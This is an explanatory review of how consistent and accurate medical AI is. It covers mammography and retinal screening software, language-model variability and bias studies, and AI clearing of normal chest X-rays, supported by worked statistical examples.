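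Agreement was lower in a test with three possible results. The program in *Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy* sorts phone photographs of the cervix into normal, indeterminate, and precancer or worse. It gave two photographs from the same visit the same result for 79% of patients (weighted kappa 0.72). Most disagreements involved the indeterminate class, but 23 of 920 patients had one photograph classed as normal and the other as precancer or worse.

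One program can also be consistent in some outputs and not in others. *Evaluating the Impact of Retinal Vessel Segmentation Metrics on Retest Reliability* used software to take 76 measurements of the retinal vessels in 28 people, whose retinas were photographed on two days up to two weeks apart. Reliability ranged from 0.31 to 0.99 depending on the measurement, with 1 being perfect.

### Another machine or a new version

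In the retinal studies, the second camera was the same model as the first. A different make can have a much larger effect. Blum, Morant and colleagues ran one commercial program on 22,673 Swiss screening examinations from three makes of mammography machine (*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, 2026). The program scores each examination from 0 to 100, and the researchers simulated recalling every woman with a score of 23 or more. That threshold would have recalled 23.5% of the women examined on the Siemens machine but 5.0% of those examined on the Philips one. On the Philips machine, it would have missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 4 of 82 on the other two machines.

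Differences between the women each machine served are unlikely to explain the gap, because scores from the Philips machine were still about 10 points lower after adjustment for age, breast density and other characteristics. The radiologists had no particular trouble with its images. An executive of the software company told the researchers that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, so the program may have been trained on few Philips images. Lowering the threshold to 16 for the Philips machine recovered four of the 12 missed cancers. A hospital that buys a new machine may therefore get different results even if it keeps the same software.

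Software updates can change individual results too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the program Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, with 10 meaning the highest risk of cancer.

| | Score of 10, old version | Rose to 10 | Fell from 10 | Score of 10, new version |
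|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 cancers found at screening | 642 | 58 | 11 | 689 |
| 200 interval cancers | 90 | 23 | 24 | 89 |

The new version was clearly better on the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. The number of interval cancers given the top score of 10 barely changed, but 47 of the 200 cases either gained or lost that score. The new version also gave a 10 to more of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily (963 of 3,071, up from 774).

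An AI system's average accuracy can stay stable even when many individual results change. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, a later version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1% on data from the original trial. The first version had 87.4% and 89.5%. The two versions could have produced these figures whether they missed mostly the same people or quite different ones.

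### Drift after deployment

Performance can also change while the software stays the same, which researchers call drift. It happens when the patients, the equipment or the way staff use the software no longer match the data the maker used to develop it.

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) set the threshold for Google's mammography program with data from 2016. In 2023, they ran the program in the background at 12 London screening sites, where it did not affect any woman's care. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, whereas the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers adjusted the threshold, and the program's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

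The program still ranked mammograms by suspicion about as well as before, but the threshold no longer suited its scores, so moving it was reasonable. Newer equipment may have been partly responsible for the mismatch. In the researchers' older data, the program had already recalled 10.9% of women examined on a newer Hologic machine, compared with 6.3% of those examined on its predecessor.

A jump in recalls shows up within weeks, but a fall in sensitivity can go unnoticed for years. Screening found cancer in 73 of the 9,266 women in the London study, or about 8 in 1,000. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, a service that screens 1,000 women a week would miss less than one more cancer a week. Many of these would be found only as interval cancers, or at the next screen three years later. Detecting such a fall takes regular audits with long follow-up.

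### Why language models vary

A language model writes its answer in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a score z for each possible next piece and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here T is a setting called the temperature. The software draws the next piece at random according to these probabilities. Suppose that at T = 1 the next word is "pneumonia" with a probability of 60% and "embolism" with 40%. Five runs would all produce the same word about 9% of the time. At T = 0.5, the probabilities become 69% and 31%, and as T approaches zero, the model always writes "pneumonia". The rest of the answer depends on the word drawn, so one early draw can lead to a different diagnosis and different tests.

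Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but some variation can remain. Computers round numbers as they add them, so a sum can depend very slightly on the order of the additions. That order can change with the number of other requests the server is handling. If two words are almost tied, the rounding may affect which one is chosen. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research that traced differences between supposedly identical runs partly to this effect. On their own computers, however, a temperature of zero gave exactly reproducible output. The effect may also depend on the model. *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026) found marked differences in reproducibility between three models that all ran at a temperature of zero.

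Even a model with no randomness can respond differently when doctors describe the same patient in different ways. One doctor might mention the chest pain first, another might start with the recent long flight, and a third might add that the patient is homeless. Any word in the input can affect the model's probabilities, even if it has no medical relevance.

### Repeating the same case

Recent models' answers still vary noticeably from run to run. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol five times on two collections of questions about hospital patients, such as which diagnoses the next admission would bring. On one collection, all five runs gave the same set of answers to 71–75% of questions, depending on how the model received the patient's data. On the other, the figure was only 30–42%. Many questions call for several diagnoses, so adding or dropping one counts as a change.

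The overall score varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points. On the less consistent collection of questions, about a third or more of the answers changed but their scores did not, presumably because one wrong diagnosis replaced another. A hospital that knew only the average score would not know that a second run might give its patient a different list of diagnoses.

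Inconsistency is more serious if the model acts on its answers. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested this with two small models that a hospital could run on its own computers. They gave each model 50 tasks in a simulated patient-record system and repeated each task five times. Some tasks called for an order only if a laboratory value required it. At a temperature of 0.7, the larger model placed at least one order in 43 of the tasks, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 26 tasks, it ordered something on some runs and nothing on others. In 28, the clinical content of the orders changed, such as the dose or the laboratory test. At a temperature of 0.05, it placed orders in 21 tasks, and the orders' clinical content never changed between runs.

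Both models failed more than two-thirds of the tasks, so these rates probably don't apply to the best current systems. The scoring is a more general problem. In 22 of the 43 tasks, the benchmark gave every run the same failing grade even though the orders differed between runs. Developers also usually run each task only once.

How often a model repeats its answer can depend on the instructions it is given. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Gates for Multimodal Large Language Models in Dental Image Interpretation*, a model that accepts both text and images read the same dental images twice under each of three sets of instructions. The two runs always gave the same answer about which side of the mouth a tooth was on. Their answers about how the tooth appeared to lie in relation to nearby anatomy matched for 92.5% of images under one set of instructions and 52.5% under another.

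*Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) tested for consistency between similar cases rather than repeated ones. Across five recent models, the average similarity in reasoning was 0.475 for cases in the same cluster and 0.472 for cases in different clusters. A doctor with a settled approach to breathlessness, for example, would probably show a bigger difference, though the score may be too coarse to detect it.

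### Changing only who the patient is

Researchers can also keep the medical facts fixed and vary the patient's background. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an experiment by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. The models directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often than patients in the reference group. They recommended a mental health assessment about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups, and advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. Neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported these differences. The figures compare groups, so they do not show the share of patients whose diagnosis or urgency changed.

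If a model recommends a scan for a rich patient but not for the same patient described as poor, a single run of each version can't show whether the difference is due to income or chance. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* therefore ran each of 32 versions of 19 cases 25 times per model. If a model recommended the scan in 20 of 25 runs for the rich patient and 10 of 25 for the poor one, income would probably be the reason. Running the model repeatedly and taking the most common answer would reduce the random variation but not remove the effect of income. In this example it would widen the gap, because the final answer would always recommend the scan for the rich patient and never for the poor one.

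### Consistent answers can be wrong

Statisticians separate these two kinds of error. Suppose a program scores the severity of a disease. The bias is the gap between its average score and the true severity, and the variance measures how far repeated scores spread around their own average. Then:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

If the true severity is 50, a program that outputs 44 every time has a bias of −6, no variance and a mean squared error of 36. An examiner whose scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 5 has no bias, a variance of 25 and a mean squared error of 25, so the examiner is more accurate despite being less consistent. Averaging four independent scores from the examiner would reduce the error to 6.25, while averaging four from the program would leave it at 36.

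A second yes-or-no result can likewise catch missed cases only if its errors differ from those of the first. Among 1,000 people with a disease, a perfectly repeatable system with 90% sensitivity misses the same 100 every time it runs. An examiner with 80% sensitivity misses 200, but if a second examiner had the same sensitivity and made independent errors, the two would both miss only 40. They would also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, together they flag almost 10%.

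IDx-DR comes close to the repeatable system in this example. Despite its 99.6% agreement, it missed 25 of the 198 people in its trial who had more than mild retinopathy. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a sensitivity of 87.2%. Repeating the test the next day would probably find few of the people it had missed, but a test a year later might find more of them if their disease had progressed.

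Language models can also be consistently wrong. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), Gemma 2 answered 200 multiple-choice medical questions in five prompt styles each, and on 77 of them it chose the same wrong answer all five times. A doctor who rephrased one of those questions as a check would have gained false confidence. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compared models on a list of serious mistakes that clinicians had validated, and found that more consistent models tended to repeat the same mistake more often when the situation was presented differently. The comparison was between different models with similar benchmark performance, so it does not show that making a given model more consistent would make it more dangerous.

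### Errors that examiners share

The figure of 40 missed patients is too optimistic for real examiners, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients have signs too subtle for either examiner to notice, and that each examiner misses another 100 of the remaining 900 at random. Each examiner still misses 200 patients. Both miss the 100 subtle cases and about 11 others, so about 111 patients go undetected, more than the 100 missed by the repeatable system.

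Kelly and colleagues' data suggest that the two readers' errors overlap heavily. Of the invasive cancers diagnosed within 39 months of a screen, the first reader had flagged 43%, the second reader had flagged 46%, and 46% were recalled after the final decision. If the readers' errors were independent, at least one of them would have flagged about 69%. Shared errors explain only part of this gap. Arbitration dismisses some women whom a reader has flagged, and at four of the five screening services the second reader could see the first reader's decision. Some of the cancers were probably also invisible at the time of the screen.

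Examiners can agree with each other even when their accuracy is low. In the dental study, two independent raters agreed on how the tooth lay in 85% of images, but each matched the reference standard in only 37.5%.

A human reader may share fewer errors with software than with a second human. When Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader with Google's program, the human and the program together found 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, but missed 40 that the two readers had found. So an AI system with a fixed bias can still be useful alongside a person who makes different errors.

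### One product in many clinics

Clinics that use the same program share its errors. If one clinic gives a patient a false all-clear, another clinic with the same software and camera would probably do the same, so a second test there offers little protection. A second doctor's errors are at least partly independent of the first doctor's.

The same uniformity makes errors easier to find. Suppose a program always misses a rare form of a disease, and 1 in 2,000 patients has that form. A clinic that tests 500 people a year will see about one such patient every four years, and its staff will have no reason to suspect a pattern. A thousand such clinics together will see about 250 a year. If someone pools their records, the pattern should stand out, and the maker can correct the program for all of them at once. Retraining a thousand doctors would take much longer and would work better for some than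 for others.

Pooling helps only if someone follows up the patients the program cleared, because until then a missed patient looks the same in the records as a healthy one. Corrections can also make some results worse. Larsen and colleagues found 11 screen-detected cancers that lost the top score in the newer version of Transpara, and the same 11 scores would have fallen at every clinic that installed the update.

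## How accurate is autonomous AI at detecting diabetic eye disease?

Three autonomous systems, IDx-DR (now sold as LumineticsCore), EyeArt and AEYE-DS, detected 87–96% of cases of more than mild diabetic retinopathy in the trials behind their US authorisation. Later studies of IDx-DR in ordinary clinics found sensitivities from 65% to 100%. Most of that spread probably comes from differences in the photographs, patients and reference standards. How much disease a test finds in a population also depends on how many people take it, which gives a photograph at a routine diabetes appointment an advantage over a separate trip to a specialist.

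### Why diabetic eye disease came first

Developers of diagnostic AI need a precise definition of the disease, and diabetic retinopathy already had one. The ETDRS scale, named after the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study, grades each retina by the damage visible in standard photographs. Levels 10 to 20 mean no retinopathy or a mild form, and "more than mild" starts at level 35. Patients with a swollen macula (macular oedema) also count as having more than mild disease. Screening services were already photographing retinas in primary care and sending the pictures to distant specialists, so software could take over one step of an existing process.

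The medical need was also clear, because early treatment protects sight. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) write in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* that half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative retinopathy go blind within five years. Yet Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, cite a figure of 15.3% for American adults in 2018.

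### From photograph to result

IDx-DR consists of two programs. The first checks whether the four photographs show the right parts of the retina and have good enough focus, colour and exposure. If they don't, it reports to the operator whether the problem is the framing or the image quality. The second program uses separate detectors for microaneurysms, bleeds, exudates (fatty deposits from leaking vessels) and other kinds of damage, and combines their outputs into one result for the patient. The developers trained the detectors on more than a million small patches of retinal images.

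In the IDx-DR trial, 65% of patients needed only one set of photographs, and about 24% needed eye drops before the software could produce a result.

### The makers' trials

IDx, the maker of IDx-DR, funded the trial and is among the authors' affiliations. To keep the company from influencing the result, an outside contractor locked the software before the trial began and held the images and outputs until the trial ended. In 2017, ten primary care clinics enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated accuracy for the 819 who had both a software result and a grade from the Wisconsin reading centre. The software flagged 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. After statistical adjustment, partly because the trial had deliberately recruited high-risk patients, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity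 90.7%.

The sensitivity was above the 85% target, but its confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target. The formal statistical test was less demanding and only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%.

The accuracy figures exclude 73 of the 892 people who completed the procedures. Forty of them had no completed grade from the reading centre, and if the software had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. The software could not read the photographs of the other 33, ten of whom had the disease. Sensitivity would be 83% (173 out of 208) if those ten were counted as missed, or 88% if they were counted as found because a clinic should refer them.

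The software did better on advanced disease. It flagged all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, and 37 of the 38 whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. Retinal thickness scans showed swelling at the centre of the macula in 19 people. The software flagged 16 of them, whereas the reading centre's graders recognised the swelling in only six from the photographs.

The EyeArt trial took place at 15 primary care and eye clinics. In *Pivotal Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Autonomous Detection*, Ipp, Liljenquist and colleagues (2021) report that 942 people consented, of whom 893 met the criteria and completed the study. Three authors are affiliated with the maker, Eyenuk, and the US National Institutes of Health provided some of the funding.

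Employees of the system's maker co-wrote the AEYE-DS paper. Its title refers to "over 1,200 patients", but that figure counts 317 people twice because they took part in two of the three trials. The total was just under 900. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues had novice operators take the photographs.

| System and camera | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) | Imageability | Patients who needed drops |
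|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, desktop | 87.2% (81.8–91.2) | 90.7% (88.3–92.7) | 96.1% | 24% |
| EyeArt, desktop | 95.5% (92.4–98.5) | 87.8% (86.3–89.5) | 97.4% | 13% |
| AEYE-DS, desktop | 93% (83–97) | 91% (88–94) | 99% | 12% |
| AEYE-DS, handheld, first trial | 92% (79–97) | 94% (90–96) | 99% | 10% |
| AEYE-DS, handheld, second trial | 93% (80–97) | 89% (85–92) | 99% | 10% |

EyeArt's specificity was 85.0% before correction for the extra high-risk patients recruited. Its accuracy figures are also per eye, whereas the others are per patient. Trained ophthalmic photographers took at least some of its pictures, while beginners took those for IDx-DR and AEYE-DS. So the table doesn't show that EyeArt would find more disease than IDx-DR in the same clinic. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues argue that AEYE-DS is more sensitive than IDx-DR, but its desktop figure comes from only about 57 people with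 the disease, and the two intervals overlap widely.

### IDx-DR at Stanford

*AI-Human Hybrid Workflow Enhances Teleophthalmology for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Dow, Khan and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of grading retinal photographs at seven clinics linked to Stanford University. For 18 months, the clinics sent the photographs to retina specialists. They then used IDx-DR for a year, with the same cameras and most of the same staff. The specialists diagnosed more than mild retinopathy at 5.6% of the visits with readable photographs, while IDx-DR reported it at 19.0%. One author owns stock in Digital Diagnostics, formerly IDx.

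The researchers compared the results from IDx-DR and from specialists who graded photographs with a retina specialist's later in-person examinations. IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 60.3% in 80 patients. The specialists who graded photographs had a sensitivity of 69.5% and a specificity of 96.9% in an overlapping group of 122 patients.

These figures probably misstate how IDx-DR performed across all of Stanford's patients, because most of those whom specialists examined had a positive or unreadable result. The published percentages imply that specialists examined 44 of about 147 patients with a positive result and found disease in 21. They examined only 36 of about 629 patients with a negative result and found disease in one. If the unexamined patients resembled the examined ones with the same result, about 70 of the 147 and 17 of the 629 had the disease. IDx-DR's sensitivity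 would then be about 80% and its specificity about 89%, close to the trial's results. The sensitivity estimate is very uncertain, because a second missed patient among the 36 would lower it to about 67%. The specificity estimate is more reliable, and it suggests that 60.3% is much too low.

Photographs that the software could not read were a bigger problem. IDx-DR gave no result at 446 of 1,222 visits (36.5%), compared with 4% of patients in the trial. The Stanford clinics did not use drops to widen patients' pupils, but staff seated patients in a dark room for two minutes so their pupils would widen. A retina specialist could read 88% of the photographs the software rejected. After more staff training, the share of visits with a result rose to over 70% in the second year.

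Dow and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if an experienced retina specialist had checked every positive result before referral. The specialist would have dismissed nearly all the false alarms, raising specificity to 98.2%, and none of the real cases, leaving sensitivity unchanged.

That is hard to reconcile with other results in the same paper. The specialists' consensus reading cleared five patients in whom both IDx-DR and the in-person examination found disease, and the experienced specialist differed from the consensus on only two of the 80 patients. The specialist must therefore have dismissed at least three real cases, which would make the combined sensitivity 82% or lower. The gain in specificity is more believable. If a specialist had also read the rejected photographs, more than 90% of visits would have produced a result.

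### Why results differ between clinics

Dow and colleagues list five other studies of IDx-DR:

| Patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1,616 at a Dutch hospital, with drops if needed | 79.4% | 93.8% |
| Patients in a Dutch diabetes care system | 68% | 86% |
| Patients in Germany | 65.2% | 66.7% |
| Patients at a Spanish hospital | 100% | 81.8% |
| 310 people under 21 | 85.7% | 79.3% |

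The choice of reference standard explains much of the low sensitivity in the second Dutch study. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review, reports that three retina specialists graded those patients' photographs by two sets of criteria. IDx-DR's sensitivity was 68% by the international criteria but 91% by a set from a European diabetes study. The software and photographs were the same both times, so the 23-point difference came entirely from which patients the specialists counted as ill.

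The reference standard also matters when the graders have more information than the software. A nearly identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory study, where experts graded the same photographs as the software. In the IDx-DR trial, the graders had three-dimensional pictures that covered more than twice as much of the retina. Graders who have only the software's pictures can't find disease that lies outside them.

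How often that happens is less clear. *Comparison of early diabetic retinopathy staging in asymptomatic patients* compared IDx-DR's results with human grading of very wide photographs in 54 patients. Only one had more serious disease than IDx-DR reported, because of a bleed near the edge of the retina. IDx-DR's two photographs per eye cover less than half the area of the traditional seven, but this seems to cause few missed cases, at least in patients without symptoms.

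Many of the patients on whom IDx-DR and an in-person examination disagree are also difficult for people to classify. At Stanford, the various human assessments of the same patient agreed well when IDx-DR matched the in-person examination (kappa 0.71), but hardly more often than expected by chance when it did not (kappa 0.06).

Pupil dilation affects how many patients get a result. In its trial, EyeArt could grade 87.4% of eyes without dilating drops and 97.4% after staff used drops on the eyes it could not grade at first. Primary care clinics often avoid the drops because they can have side effects or because staff may not be allowed to give them. A trial that uses drops when necessary will therefore report a higher share of gradable eyes than a clinic that never uses them would get.

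Accuracy can also fall with a cheaper, handheld camera. LumineticsGo is a version of IDx-DR for such a camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, a study funded by the product's maker, explains that the camera takes one picture per eye, with less contrast and less of the retina in view. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, who have a competing product, cite a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 82% for LumineticsGo. However, AEYE-DS did about equally well with handheld and desktop cameras.

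The mismatch was larger in India, where software developed on hospital pictures of dilated eyes was used on pictures that field workers took from house to house, with a handheld camera and without dilating drops. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* reports a sensitivity of about 72% among 11,199 people.

### Large studies in routine screening

Google's program ARDA has screened more than 600,000 people at Aravind Eye Hospitals and partner sites in southern India. Brant and colleagues, many of them at Google, drew a random sample of 4,537 patients and had American ophthalmologists grade one photograph from each. For severe or proliferative retinopathy, ARDA had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4%. It graded four severe cases as moderate, which would still have led to a referral.

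These figures are not directly comparable with IDx-DR's 87.2%, because severe disease is easier to recognise than moderate disease. The ophthalmologists also graded the same photographs as the software, and the researchers kept only those on which all three graders reached a consensus, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. ARDA could not grade 20.9% of the photographs, and the ophthalmologists could not grade 13.1%. Not every site used ARDA autonomously. Diabetes clinics relied on the photographs and ARDA, but an ophthalmologist reviewed or examined the patients at other sites.

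Smaller programmes often have too few patients with serious disease to measure sensitivity well. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* covers 1,051 patients who had retinal photographs taken without pupil-dilating drops between April and December 2025. The program, DAIRET, flagged all 25 patients with moderate retinopathy, but with so few cases the true sensitivity could be as low as 86%. None of the patients had severe disease. About one in eleven of the 271 people DAIRET flagged had disease that called for a referral.

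Two older EyeArt studies are much larger. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a sensitivity of 95.7% across 30,405 screening episodes in the English national programme. *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System* (Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues, 2019) reports 91.3% sensitivity and 91.1% specificity for 101,710 visits to American clinics. Eyenuk employees took part in that study, which used stored photographs. Together, these studies suggest that a sensitivity of around 90% is achievable in routine screening if most photographs are readable.

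### Finding more disease by testing more people

Accuracy figures cover only people who take the test. Wolf and colleagues measured how many people aged 8 to 21 completed a diabetic eye examination in ACCESS, a randomised trial. Half had an IDx-DR test at their diabetes clinic. The others were referred to an eye specialist and taught why the examination matters. All 81 participants in the AI group completed an examination, compared with 18 of 82 in the referral group within six months. At least one author was affiliated with Digital Diagnostics, and the FDA had not cleared the software for this age group.

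The 100% figure is partly due to the study design, because everyone had already agreed to join an eye-screening trial and those in the AI group did not need another appointment. In an ordinary clinic, some patients would refuse the photograph or leave before having it taken. But the 78-percentage-point gap is so large that much of it would probably remain.

IDx-DR flagged 25 young people. Judged against a retina specialist's review of the photographs, the software had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%, which implies that about ten of the 25 had the disease and 15 did not. The 18 examinations in the referral group found no disease. The paper also reports that 64% of patients in the AI group went on to see a specialist, compared with 22% in the referral group. These percentages have different denominators, since the first is 16 of the 25 patients the software flagged and the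 second is 18 of all 82 patients in the referral group. Similar numbers of patients saw a specialist in each group, but those in the AI group were much more likely to need to.

For a whole population, the share of disease that a test finds is:

share found = uptake × imageability × sensitivity

Suppose 40% of people with diabetes go to a specialist, who can examine all of them and finds 95% of the cases of more than mild retinopathy. The specialist then finds 0.40 × 0.95, or 38%, of all such cases in the population. If 80% instead take an AI test that gives a result for 90% of them and has a sensitivity of 87%, the test finds 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.87, or about 63%.

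| | Specialist examination | AI test |
|---|---|---|
| People who attend | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Attending people who have the disease | 400 | 800 |
| Of those, people who get a result | 400 | 720 |
| Disease found | 380 | 626 |
| People a specialist needs to see | 4,000 | 2,074 |

The less accurate test finds 246 more cases, and would find more than the specialist if more than 49% of people took it. With a specificity of 90%, it also requires about half as many specialist appointments. It refers 2,074 people, made up of 626 true positives, 648 false alarms and 800 people whose photographs were unreadable.

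This advantage depends on readable photographs. At Stanford's 36.5% rate of unreadable photographs, the AI test would find 442 cases and send about 3,800 people to specialists, nearly as many as if everyone in the first group had gone directly.

A positive result also has to lead to an appointment. The AI test in the table would refer 706 of the 1,000 people with the disease, including 80 whose photographs were unreadable. If 64% of the 706 saw a specialist, as in ACCESS, that would be about 452 people, more than 380. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a review, reports that only 35.5% did so within three months at Stanford. At that rate, about 251 would see a specialist and the AI programme would do worse, because it needs 54% of those referred to attend to break even.

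The example also assumes that people who skip specialist examinations are no more likely to have retinopathy than those who attend. Wolf and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that non-white young people were less likely to have had an eye examination and more likely to have retinopathy. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a test that reaches these patients would find more disease than the example suggests.

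### Other eye diseases

Like IDx-DR, EyeArt screens only for diabetic eye disease. Lim and colleagues point out that photographic screening also does not check whether a patient needs glasses, or examine the front of the eye or the outer retina.

In the IDx-DR trial, the graders saw an enlarged hollow in the optic disc, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 of the 819 people. The software did not flag six of them, of whom about two probably had some form of glaucoma. It also did not flag 13 of the 26 people with deposits or thinning that can indicate macular degeneration. Abràmoff and colleagues note that evidence that screening helps was strong for diabetic retinopathy but lacking for glaucoma and macular degeneration. That is a reason not to require the software to detect those two diseases, but a patient may still wrongly take a negative result to mean that her eyes are healthy.

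The software sometimes catches other diseases by accident. EyeArt flagged sight-threatening retinopathy in one eye with a blocked retinal vein and in another with a swollen optic disc. IDx-DR flagged a patient at Stanford who had a blocked vein. All three count as false alarms in the accuracy figures, although a specialist would want to see such patients.

### Differences between patients

Older people are more likely to have unreadable photographs, probably because they more often have cataracts and their pupils widen less. In the Indian sample, ARDA could not grade 32.5% of photographs from people over 60, compared with 14.9% from younger people.

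Younger people seem to get more false alarms. IDx-DR's specificity was higher in people over 65, and Abràmoff and colleagues suggest that the software can mistake the shiny surface of a young retina for exudates. DAIRET's specificity was also lower in people under 65 and in those with type 1 diabetes. But in the second handheld trial of AEYE-DS, results were slightly better for people under 55.

The IDx-DR trial found no significant effect of race or sex on accuracy, and Stanford's disputed results showed no clear pattern by race either. But the trial had only 198 cases of disease and Stanford examined only 80 patients, so both studies could have missed moderate differences. The trial's accuracy figures also left out 34 of 265 Black participants (13%), compared with 39 of the other 627 (6%). Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, although the paper describes the included and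 excluded groups as not significantly different by race. Some of the 34 excluded Black participants had no reading-centre grade and others had photographs that the software could not read, so the trial's photography may be part of the cause.

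## Can AI clear normal mammograms and chest X-rays without a radiologist?

In three large studies from Britain and Spain, AI would have cleared between 12% and 64% of all chest X-rays or screening mammograms without a radiologist. Radiologists had found something important in roughly 1 in 400 to 1 in 1,800 of the cleared images. These rates leave out any disease that both the software and the radiologists missed, and for chest X-rays they depend heavily on what counts as normal.

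Using AI to clear normal images is attractive because it would reduce the number radiologists have to read. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report. In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, although more than 99 in 100 women turn out to have no cancer.

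### Choosing the threshold

The operator of a clearing program sets the threshold on its abnormality score low enough that very few images from diseased patients score below it. The program reports every image below the threshold as normal without a radiologist viewing it. A radiologist reads the rest as usual.

A false alarm costs little in this arrangement, because it only sends the image to the radiologist who would have read it anyway. A miss leaves the patient with a normal report that nobody has checked. The threshold therefore has to give a very high sensitivity, and the specificity then largely determines how much reading the hospital saves:

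share cleared = (1 − p) × specificity + p × (1 − sensitivity)

Here p is the share of images that are abnormal. The first term covers the normal images that the program correctly clears, and the second covers the abnormal ones that it clears by mistake.

Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, measured this trade-off on films from 1,961 adults at four Danish hospitals. Two chest radiologists, who did not see the software's output, judged 1,231 films abnormal ("remarkable") and 730 normal or essentially normal ("unremarkable"). The software was Annalise's Enterprise CXR, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out 'unremarkable' chest x-rays?*. It normally lists individual findings, so Annalise adapted it to give one overall score per film. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the published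 sensitivities and counts.

| Sensitivity | Normal films cleared | Abnormal films cleared | Share of all films cleared | Abnormal share of cleared films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 of 730 (24.5%) | 1 | 9% | 0.6% |
| 99.0% | 344 of 730 (47.1%) | about 12 | 18% | 3% |
| 98.0% | 385 of 730 (52.7%) | about 25 | 21% | 6% |

Lowering the sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% clears another 165 normal films but also wrongly clears about 11 more abnormal ones. Lowering it further to 98.0% clears only 41 more normal films and wrongly clears about 12 more abnormal ones, which is a much worse trade-off. Louis Plesner, the lead author, says in RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) that software could potentially have reported more than 20% of all films. Only the 98.0% setting reaches that share.

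The 99.9% figure is based on a single missed film, so the true sensitivity at that setting could be as low as about 99.5%. The researchers also chose the thresholds using the same films they used to measure specificity. A hospital has to set its threshold in advance, and the Swiss comparison of mammography machines found that the same threshold can work very differently on different equipment.

The results also depend on the patients. Half of these hospital patients were over 72, and nearly two-thirds of the films were abnormal. If only 10% had been abnormal, as might happen at routine health checks, the 99.0% setting would clear about 42% of all films instead of 18%, assuming the same accuracy. About 1 in 425 cleared films would then be abnormal, instead of 1 in 30.

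### Which abnormalities the software misses

Because a missed tumour matters far more than a missed scar, a chest radiologist graded the severity of every miss in the Danish study, without knowing whether the software or the original report had made it. A miss was critical if the radiologist would, for example, have phoned the referring doctor at once or explicitly asked for follow-up imaging. It was clinically significant if the finding called for some other action, and insignificant if the finding belonged in the report but would change nothing.

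The original radiology reports missed 158 abnormal films, a sensitivity of 87.2%. When the researchers set the software to the same sensitivity, it also missed 158.

| Grade of miss | Software | Original reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Insignificant | 80 | 100 |

The difference in critical misses is unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.01), but the other two differences could be. Plesner's explanation in the RSNA release is that radiologists consider the patient's clinical situation when they interpret a film, and the software does not.

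The way the study counted misses may also have contributed. A radiologist who sees a trivial old scar may deliberately leave it out of the report, and the study would count that as a miss. Such omissions lower the reports' sensitivity without harming anyone. Software set to the same sensitivity can miss just as many findings, and more of those can be serious.

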